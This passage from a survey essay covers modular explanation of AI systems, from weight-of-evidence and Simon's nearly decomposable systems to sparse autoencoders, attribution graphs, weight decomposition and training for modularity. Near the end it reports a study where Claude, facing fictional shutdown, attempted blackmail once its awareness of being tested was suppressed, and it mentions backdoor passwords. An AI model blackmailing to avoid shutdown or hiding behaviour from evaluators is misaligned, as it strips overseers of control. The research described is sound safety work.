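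The shortcut fails completely for exclusive-or, a function that takes two bits, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. Knowing either bit alone leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each bit has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of evidence of zero. Adding the two zeros leaves the probability at one half, although the two bits together determine the answer.

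The exact method gives the right answer but divides the credit between the bits arbitrarily. Whichever bit comes first has a weight of zero, and the other has an infinite weight because it rules out one of the answers. Reversing the order swaps the weights. Neither order shows that the answer depends on whether the bits differ.

Putting both bits in one module would solve this, but some systems would need a much larger module. For example, suppose a system checks whether a string of 1,000 random bits has an even number of ones. Knowing any 999 of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a single module would have to contain all 1,000.

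Yet that system is easy to explain, because a person can go through the bits one at a time and remember only whether the count so far is odd or even. Each step is a module that passes a single bit to the next. A system that cannot be divided into separate pieces of evidence may still be easy to divide into steps.

### Few large modules or many small ones

Dividing 100 facts into ten modules of ten gives the reader ten items to look at first and ten more whenever she opens a module. Six levels of this grouping would cover a million facts. With one module per fact, the overview would be as long as the original list, and with a single module, she would still have to deal with the whole list inside it. But equal modules only help if they follow the system's own divisions. If the two input bits of an exclusive-or were put in separate modules, each module would be simple, but the explanation would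 be useless because the output depends on both bits together.

The same choice arises in the weight-of-evidence method when there are many possible answers. Comparing flu with every other disease at once is hard to follow, so the method can first explain why the program favoured viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it favoured flu over other viral ones. If there is no natural grouping, the method looks for a split that the evidence strongly supports, penalising very uneven ones. Narrowing 100,000 diseases down to one by repeated halving takes about 17 steps, compared with nearly 100,000 if they are ruled out one by one.

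The researchers tested the method with ten machine-learning practitioners, who used it to explain how a program sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, which took about 40 minutes. The explanations ruled out categories in stages, and seven of the ten participants used them to answer accurately why the program had rejected certain categories. All ten switched between groups of inputs for an overview and single inputs for details. The study was too small for statistical analysis, but it suggests that people want to choose the size of the modules themselves.

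Readers can also skip modules that do not concern them. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that someone investigating one part of a large decision tree can ignore most of the rest. A balanced tree with 1,024 endings has 1,023 forks, but any one decision passes through only ten of them. The drawback is that a reader who follows only that decision learns nothing about the other 1,013 forks.

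How much fits comfortably into a module depends on what the reader already knows. Sokol and Vogt cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and note that repeated exposure lets them combine several items into one. Someone who knows the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA can remember the letters CIAFBINSA as three items instead of nine. Similarly, a doctor may treat a familiar set of symptoms as a single item where a patient sees a list.

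### What a new concept costs the reader

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how long people take to use different kinds of explanation in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote short lists of rules that supposedly explained an AI system's recommendations of food or medicine for aliens, which they chose so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one input would affect whether a recommendation was right.

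The researchers ran six experiments, three about food and three about medicine, and recruited 150 people online for each. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, and six people who took over five minutes on a single question, which left 367 of the 900. They varied the length of the rules from two to ten lines, the number of new concepts from one to five, and the number of times each condition appeared from two to five. A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. The explanation either named and defined it once or spelled it out every time.

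Extra concepts added roughly 20 seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer. Extra length added about 10 seconds, but this effect was statistically significant for only one of the two subjects. Repeated conditions made no significant difference to the time. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations probably slowed them down instead of causing mistakes.

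People were faster when the explanation spelled the concept out each time instead of using a name for it, by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. The names may have slowed people down by making them consult two lines instead of one, as the short description of Simon's square does.

This result counts against dividing an explanation into more modules than it needs, but the experiment removed two of the main benefits of modules. Every question required all the concepts, so nobody could save time by skipping some. Each question was also about a different alien, so people had little chance to learn a concept once and keep using it. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ute Schmid and others, in which people were sometimes faster when they recognised the intermediate concepts.

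People usually took longest to answer questions about a changed input, and they got them wrong more often than simple predictions. Weld's test of intelligibility requires the ability to answer such questions. Someone may be able to follow an explanation from inputs to output and still find it hard to say what would happen if an input were different.

### Errors that no single module shows

A clearly divided model can even make some errors harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed numbers and added up the results. Some people had a model that used two facts and others had one that used eight. Within each group, some could see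 the model's numbers and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models' predictions agreed on nearly all of them.

Such a model is about as modular as possible. In the simpler version, each bathroom adds $350,000 and each square foot adds $1,000, and neither amount depends on the other.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two numbers were the best at predicting the model's prices. But they followed those prices no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's prices, although on average everyone would have done better by accepting the model's price. The model's price for the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, was much too high, and people who could see the model's numbers corrected it less than people who could not.

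The error occurs because the model ignores the relation between the number of bathrooms and the number of bedrooms. It may be reasonable to pay $350,000 for a second bathroom in a large apartment, but not for a third in an apartment with one bedroom. Someone who checks the price of a bathroom and the price of a square foot separately may find nothing wrong with either, because the mistake is in how the model combines them.

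The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's, and those who could see its numbers did no worse than the others at correcting the error. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who could see the numbers again did worse, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms largely removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment.

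The experiments involved laypeople and one kind of model. Visible numbers can be more useful to someone who is looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see how much each bathroom added to the model's predicted price. A modular explanation might therefore work better if it came with a warning about cases where the modules interact unusually.

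### When separation distorts the system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects more generally that analysing a complex system in parts can distort it. People who do this usually assume that each part works independently and behaves alone as it does in the whole, that there are no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions between parts, and that they can examine interactions two at a time. All of these assumptions can be false in a complex system.

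For example, suppose a thermostat in one of Simon's rooms controls a heater in another. Someone who studies only the heated room will see the heater come on for no apparent reason. Examining parts in pairs can fail too. If a system checks whether three random bits contain an even number of ones, any two of the bits give no information about the answer, which all three together determine.

The best reply is that these assumptions only have to be approximately true, and people can measure how close they come. In Simon's building, the thermostat would create a strong link between two rooms, and an engineer who found it could treat the two rooms as one module. Simon made a similar adjustment for economies, where most industries have strong links with only a few others, but consumers have strong links with nearly all of them. He kept the division into industries and gave consumers a special role.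 In an AI system, a researcher can change one part's activity and measure how much the others respond. She can also predict the whole system's behaviour from its parts and count the mistakes.

Even when ε is small, the effects of weak links can add up over time. If 1 per cent of the temperature difference between two rooms disappears each hour, about 10 per cent is gone after ten hours and 63 per cent after a hundred. An explanation that treats the rooms as separate is good for the first few hours but poor by the end of the week. The same can happen in an AI system that works through thousands of steps.

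A link may also be almost always weak but very strong in one case. In the earlier secret-password example, the part that detects the password has no effect on the rest of the system for typical inputs, so averaging over those inputs would make the two look like separate modules. Simon's ε is an upper limit on the strength of every link, not an average, so in principle it would rule out this mistake. But to measure ε correctly, a researcher would have to find the password or examine the mechanism that detects it.

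Simon believed that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, but he recognized that they might only seem common because complex systems without such a structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. His main reason for thinking the pattern is real comes from evolution, where complex things form much faster if they can be assembled from smaller parts that are already stable.

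This argument does not directly apply to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts all of a network's parameters together and does not need any part to work on its own first. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training produces circuits that people can study separately.

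## Finding modules inside trained networks

A network's visible parts include its neurons, its layers and, in a language model, its attention heads. But engineers choose these parts before training, and nothing in gradient descent keeps a concept or a step of reasoning inside one of them. Anyone who wants to explain the trained network in modules first has to find the useful boundaries.

### Why neurons make poor modules

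A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for something, such as a word sense or a shape. Neurons in language models often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes it hard to read a network neuron by neuron. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which researchers call superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

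Two numbers, for example, can hold three features. Suppose feature A adds (1, 0) to the pair, B adds (−0.5, 0.87) and C adds (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn on graph paper, these are three arrows of equal length, evenly spaced around a circle. To measure a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the pair by that feature's own two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. When only A is present, this correctly gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. When A and B are both present, the pair is (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements for A and B are only 0.5 each. When all three are present, they cancel out and every measurement is 0.

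The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once. Most text meets this condition, since a sentence about Texas is unrelated to most of what a model knows about. But the two numbers are useless as modules. If the first number is −0.5, either B or C could be present, and someone who studied only the second number would never discover A.

### Dictionaries of features

Researchers can recover such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the recorded activations x of the first. One half of it turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. The other half gives each feature a direction dᵢ, like the arrows above, and tries to rebuild the activations as x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. In a common version, training reduces the sum

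‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for fewer active features. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A good dictionary for the example above would describe the pair (1, 0) as "A at strength 1". In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

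Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. AI models can draft these labels, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found labels written by people more reliable. People also mislabel features. The researchers at first thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

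A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network, but not the calculation that leads from one point to the next. A transcoder approximates that calculation for a layer of neurons by learning to predict the layer's output from its input, using sparse features in between. Researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

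A cross-layer transcoder shortens explanations. In one example, the average route from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But the shorter route may be less faithful to the original model. With separate transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues could see features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated steps into single features, so if the original model contains the same chain, the shorter explanation leaves it out.

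### From Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out one identifiable computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, searched for circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other and on the answer.

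They began by replacing the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder that had 30 million features, adding an error term wherever its output differed from the original. They also held the attention patterns fixed, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. These two corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

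The next step was to trace influence. With attention fixed, the direct effects of features on one another simply add up. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. To take invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 3.5, and "say Austin" becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. A reader can see that Texas supplied more than half of the total, and that nobody can account for the last 0.3.

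Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers pruned it. They first took the absolute value of each connection and rescaled the results so that the influences on each feature added up to 1. The table of these direct influences is A, A² contains the influences over two steps, A³ contains those over three, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … covers every route. For example, if "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the influence on "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the influence on "say Austin", then "Dallas" has a two-step influence of 0.3 on "say Austin". A direct connection of 0.1 between them would bring the total to 0.4. The researchers then removed the features with the least influence on the answer.

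Pruning a graph makes it easier to understand but less faithful to the model, and this tradeoff can be measured. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by the share of input to its important features that comes from other features in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned parts. One of their graphs, for an acronym, scored 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

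Lindsey and colleagues then grouped features with similar roles by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model was not limited to one method.

The diagram described the replacement, so the researchers' last step was to test it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave answers that were not capitals. They also suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

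The swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not lead the model to name the capital of California. The other tests suggest that the two branches are nearly separate modules, since changing one had little effect on the other. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured any effects, which made it harder to fit the diagram to the results. Because their procedure guarantees that some of the effects inside the network will match the graph, they rely mainly on changes in the model's answers.

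### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without the error terms, the replacement's predictions often differ from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement and the original had the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) in 50 per cent of cases. They left out easy cases, in which the original gave its top token a probability of at least 80 per cent, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

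The smaller model's transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token on average. Haiku's transcoder had an error of 21.7 per cent, although it had 30 million features and 235 were active per token.

The unexplained part is larger for some inputs than for others. In one example, the prompt was a request for malware, written in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder is trained on typical text and is likely to do worst on unusual text, which is often where people most need an explanation.

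Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they also don't explain why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model had identified that option as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method that finds the signals behind each attention decision without a replacement model, which avoids any mismatch between a replacement and the original.

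The graphs predict the effects of changes fairly well over short distances. Across pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the differences grew from layer to layer, much as small leaks of heat add up between Simon's rooms.

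Dictionary features can also be smaller than the modules people want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during". Features became more specific as the dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary captures more of the model but also requires people to do more grouping by hand.

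Researchers outside Anthropic have taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Dividing the weights

A transcoder imitates a network with different machinery, and even a perfect imitation of its outputs might work differently inside. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing up the network's own weights. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, or matrix, and the method writes this matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

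W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has two directions, v and u. It measures how much of v is in the input and adds that much of u to the output.

Modules are hard to find because the same matrix can be divided in many ways, and the better division depends on the inputs the network receives. Suppose a matrix doubles each of two inputs. One division has a piece that doubles the first input and a piece that doubles the second. In another, one piece sends the sum of the inputs to both outputs, while the other subtracts the second input from the first, adds the result to the first output and subtracts it from the second. With inputs of 3 and 1, the second division gives 4 + 2 and 4 − 2, or 6 and 2, the same as doubling. But if the two inputs are always either equal or exact opposites, the second division is better because it needs only one piece at a time, while the first always needs both.

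In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for pieces that add up to the network's original weights, with a remainder to cover any difference. They want each piece to be simple, the network to need as few pieces as possible for any one input, and the unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination without changing the output. The last condition matters because two pieces may cancel out. If one adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both could wrongly seem unnecessary, even though removing only one would change the result.

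There are usually far too many combinations to test them all. An earlier method tested some at random. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations that do the most damage and train the pieces to withstand them. An explanation that passes such a test is more likely to hold when people combine it with explanations of other inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In their own comparison, the pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting into overly specific ones. Some attention calculations, including one that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is", were spread over several heads, so treating each head as a module would have split them up. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which suggests that they understood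 that part well enough to modify it predictably.

A four-layer model is tiny by current standards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, adapted the approach to larger models by linking each piece of a matrix to a feature in the network's activity, so that the piece is active only when the feature is. They also trained the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which avoids having to measure each piece's effect on the final answer many layers later.

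To test whether the pieces were interpretable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model five snippets of text, four that activated the same piece and one from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from the language model Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 0.62, while the method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 0.20, the score expected from guessing.

Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because they found its effects mixed or negative. That may make the pieces easier to read but less reliable as parts of a larger explanation. Their model, Qwen-3-8B, has 8 billion parameters, but they divided only one of its many weight matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues divided a whole model.

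### A shared workspace

Modules are easiest to explain when each affects only a few others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that some of the activity in Anthropic's Claude models is available to many different calculations at once, which seems to be the opposite arrangement. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this activity to the brain activity that a person can describe and use for deliberate planning, as opposed to the activity that adjusts her posture.

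To find this activity, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change at a middle layer affects the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gave them a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Shifting the model's activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later. Averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from the way the model uses that word in one particular context. At a typical point in the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were active together, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

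This small share has a large effect on multi-step answers. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" was present in the workspace, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

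Different calculations could use the same entry. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the intended answer. When the researchers doubled the strength of the swap, 101 did. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

A shared workspace could make a modular explanation much simpler. If modules communicated only through the workspace, a reader would have to follow one connection per module instead of one for every pair of modules. A person could also read the workspace's contents, since they are a list of 25 words, although these words cover only concepts that fit into a single token.

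But finding a word in the workspace does not show which modules use it. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the workspace about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who read only the workspace would have expected the swap to change the continuation too.

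The workspace also creates the kind of dependence Leveson warns about, because changing one entry can affect many calculations. Researchers could set the workspace apart, as Simon did with consumers, and look for modules in the rest of the network, but Gurnee and colleagues do not provide evidence that the rest consists of self-contained modules. On present evidence, the workspace helps people follow a model's intermediate steps on tasks that need them, but it leaves most of the network's activity unexplained.

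### Parts and the whole

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) argue that explainable AI has relied on a divide-and-conquer strategy, which does not show how a trained system works as a whole. They think safety requires this understanding. They want researchers to keep studying parts, but to coordinate several discovery strategies, as life scientists do, to find out how a system's parts are organised and what each contributes to the whole.

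The objection partly applies to attribution graphs. The graph for Dallas explains one answer to one prompt, and many such graphs would be more like a collection of anecdotes than a theory of the model. Chris Olah answers that understanding can grow outwards from small parts. Once people understand one circuit, they know something about the features that feed into it and those it affects, and can study them next.

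Arithmetic is the most encouraging case so far. Ameisen and colleagues first studied one sum, 36 + 59, and found that Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate routes, then combines them. They then looked at the features active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections between these features made sense, and together the connections formed a more general version of the circuit for the single sum. The result is still long, since even in the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features play a prominent part in adding two such numbers.

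Ameisen and colleagues found that, outside arithmetic, connections that hold across all prompts were hard to understand. Millions of features share the same channels, so two features can appear strongly connected even if they are never active together. Ignoring pairs that are rarely active together removes many of these misleading connections, but it also removes some real ones. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together. Haiku has such a circuit, in which features for familiar people and things suppress the features for "can't answer". So growing outwards from small parts works only if researchers can tell which connections are real.

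### Whether complete reverse engineering is realistic

In 2025, some researchers rejected the goal of explaining a large model completely from its parts. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that researchers should start from large-scale patterns of activity instead. In December, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now prefer practical problems where they can measure whether a method helps.

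Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that researchers have been finding simpler and more faithful circuits than before, including in networks trained to be sparse.

Both lines of research have continued in 2026. Bushnaq and colleagues are still trying to account for all of a network's weights, while Gurnee and colleagues got a practical result from a small part of the activity. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its workspace. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The ordinary test had missed this tendency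 because the model recognized that the situation was artificial, and the researchers found it without a complete explanation of the model.

Partial methods are therefore already useful for finding problems, but much less useful for ruling them out. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the workspace, and they note that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it. To rule out a secret password, an engineer would also need to know what is in the roughly one-fifth of Haiku's activity that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The ambitious aim still makes sense for that purpose, but the whole model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided up has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Qwen-3-8B, which is much smaller than the most capable systems.

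## Building AI systems out of parts that people understand

Researchers who look for modules in a trained network have to work with whatever structure training produced. Developers could instead require understandable parts from the start, as engineers do with aircraft and most software.

### Search and design

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes search from design as ways of making something that works. In search, such as gradient descent, people specify a test, and an automatic process tries a vast number of candidates and keeps what scores well. In design, people develop both the thing and a true explanation of why it works, and they choose its structure partly to keep that explanation simple.

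Flint describes design as a loop in which an engineer builds something, learns from it how the materials behave, and then rearranges it into parts that each have a short description. Programmers who never rearrange their code end up with a tangle that nobody can safely change. Those who settle on the parts before building anything tend to choose badly, because they don't understand the problem yet. Searching for a network that passes a given test doesn't include a rearranging step, and Flint argues that most networks that would pass have no easily described parts.

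Flint's main example is a neural network that learns to sort lists of whole numbers. Training conditions are nearly ideal because the developer can generate unlimited examples and knows the right answer to each. But any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and even if the network passes every test, nobody knows what it will do beyond those limits. If a single mistake could kill people, Flint would not rely on the network until he had taken it apart and understood the pieces.

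When people design a sorting routine, one argument can show that it works on every list. A simple routine repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to the end of a new list. After each step, the new list is in order, and no remaining number is smaller than the new list's last entry. The next step preserves both properties, so the finished list is in order, however long it is.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, objects that the example requires perfection. He would trust the network over a person if future inputs resembled the tests. He also thinks it is better to avoid systems in which one wrong output is catastrophic. Flint concedes that his example is extreme, but he expects advanced AI systems to have some requirements that they must meet every time. A formal proof could also show that a program sorts correctly even if nobody understands the program, but only if somebody can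 state exactly what counts as success. That is easy for sorting but not for giving good legal advice.

### Why modules also need a true account

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, points out that search produces modules too. Evolution is a search process, and living things are modular at many scales, with bones for support, muscles for movement and a gut for digestion. Modules also help the search, because changing one part is then less likely to disrupt the others. Ngo expects deep learning to produce fairly modular systems for similar reasons.

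Flint agrees, but argues that comprehensibility consists of modularity plus stories, meaning simple and accurate accounts of what the parts do. Trees are modular in many ways, yet after centuries of study biologists are still working out how they function. Human engineering does not always stay modular either. After some 20 years of optimisation, a central function of the database program MySQL has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables.

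Paul Christiano asks whether a system works because of its story or because it passed an evaluation. If researchers search for a network and a helpful story about it at the same time, the network still works only because it scored well, and Christiano thinks the result might be about as unsafe as before. Flint replies that an air conditioner doesn't work because of its manual either, and the manual only has to be accurate. But he accepts that a process that only compares scores can't check whether a story is accurate. He would therefore build the system and its story together, piece by piece, and he wants researchers to find ways to automate this so that it can compete with search.

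An experiment by Mike Wu and colleagues illustrates Christiano's worry. They trained networks for medical diagnosis under pressure to give answers that a small decision tree could imitate. On one task, the tree and the network agreed in about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. Flint was disappointed because the pressure applied only to the network's outputs, so the tree does not show how the network reaches them. The tree also doesn't help in the remaining cases, where a doctor would most want to know why the two disagree.

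### Turning a network into readable code

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a stricter goal, which he calls mechanistic transparency. Developers would have tools that turn a network into something like program code, with steps such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each step would break down into simpler ones, until the pieces were small enough for a person to work out with pen and paper within an hour.

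The code has to be faithful, meaning that if somebody replaces every step with its own code, all the way down, the result should be the original network or close enough that the differences don't matter. Filan adds that developers should probably deploy this reconstructed version, since it is the one they have an exact explanation for. The steps also have to mean something to people. Splitting a 256-layer network into "the first 128 layers" and "the last 128 layers" gives a perfectly faithful two-step program but explains nothing.

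In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan hopes that training can favour transparency with little or no loss of performance, partly because many different networks perform about equally well on the same task, so some of them should be understandable. Shah replies that having many networks doesn't mean any are understandable, just as having many professional basketball players doesn't mean any are short. He points to a speech-recognition task on which a neural network scored about 0.95 and a small decision tree about 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1.

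Shah also doubts developers could afford it. He estimated that training one image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand it. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. He expected the ratio to be lower for larger systems, partly because their data costs more. Filan thinks later attempts will also be cheaper, because researchers now know better what to look for. He adds that no one person has to understand the whole system. A laptop manufacturer understands its laptops well enough if its engineers, between them, understand the parts and how they fit together.

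### Building up or training all at once

Shah describes two procedures that might give developers a modular system they understand. They could train small networks for narrow jobs, work out how each one functions, combine them into larger modules, and repeat. They would then understand the final system much as a manufacturer understands its laptops. They could instead train one large network on the whole task, adding pressure for it to form modules, and try to understand it afterwards. Shah compares this to studying a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had made one.

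Building an AI system out of parts that people understand makes the whole easier to understand, but Shah thinks it would make the system much less competitive, because training a whole network at once is so effective. Filan also has doubts, because small networks that do very concrete tasks may not combine into a general system, and errors might cascade across a huge number of them. He therefore worked on adding pressure during training.

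As a compromise, Shah also suggests that developers could train a moderately capable network all at once, study its modules, and use those modules in training a more capable one. The first network would be an intermediate technology. Whether its modules would remain recognisable after further training is an open question.

### How pressure enters training

To favour a certain structure, developers can add a penalty to the error E, as they do for a sparse autoencoder, so that training reduces

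E + λR

where R is low for networks with the structure they want, and λ again sets how much the penalty counts. Brain-inspired modular training, which Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced in 2023, gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. In its simplest form,

R = Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between neurons i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to R if the neurons are one unit apart, but 2 if they are four units apart. Long connections therefore survive only if they reduce the error a lot, and neurons that work together tend to end up side by side. The networks that resulted were visibly modular, but the tasks were simple ones, such as calculating a formula.

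No such penalty measures comprehensibility itself. R measures only the length and strength of connections, and a compact group of neurons could still compute something that nobody can describe. Evan Hubinger notes that developers can also turn a tool for inspecting finished networks into a training objective. This brings the penalty closer to measuring comprehensibility, but the network could learn to score well on the tool without becoming easier to understand.

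### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code with a strict limit, instead of a penalty, on the number of nonzero entries in each weight matrix. After every training step, they kept the weights that were largest in magnitude and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, for example, a matrix with entries 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The limit started loose and tightened during training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that spreading a concept over many neurons becomes difficult.

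To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. They removed a part by fixing its activity at its average, so that it no longer responded to the input. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did badly on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

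One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model produces.

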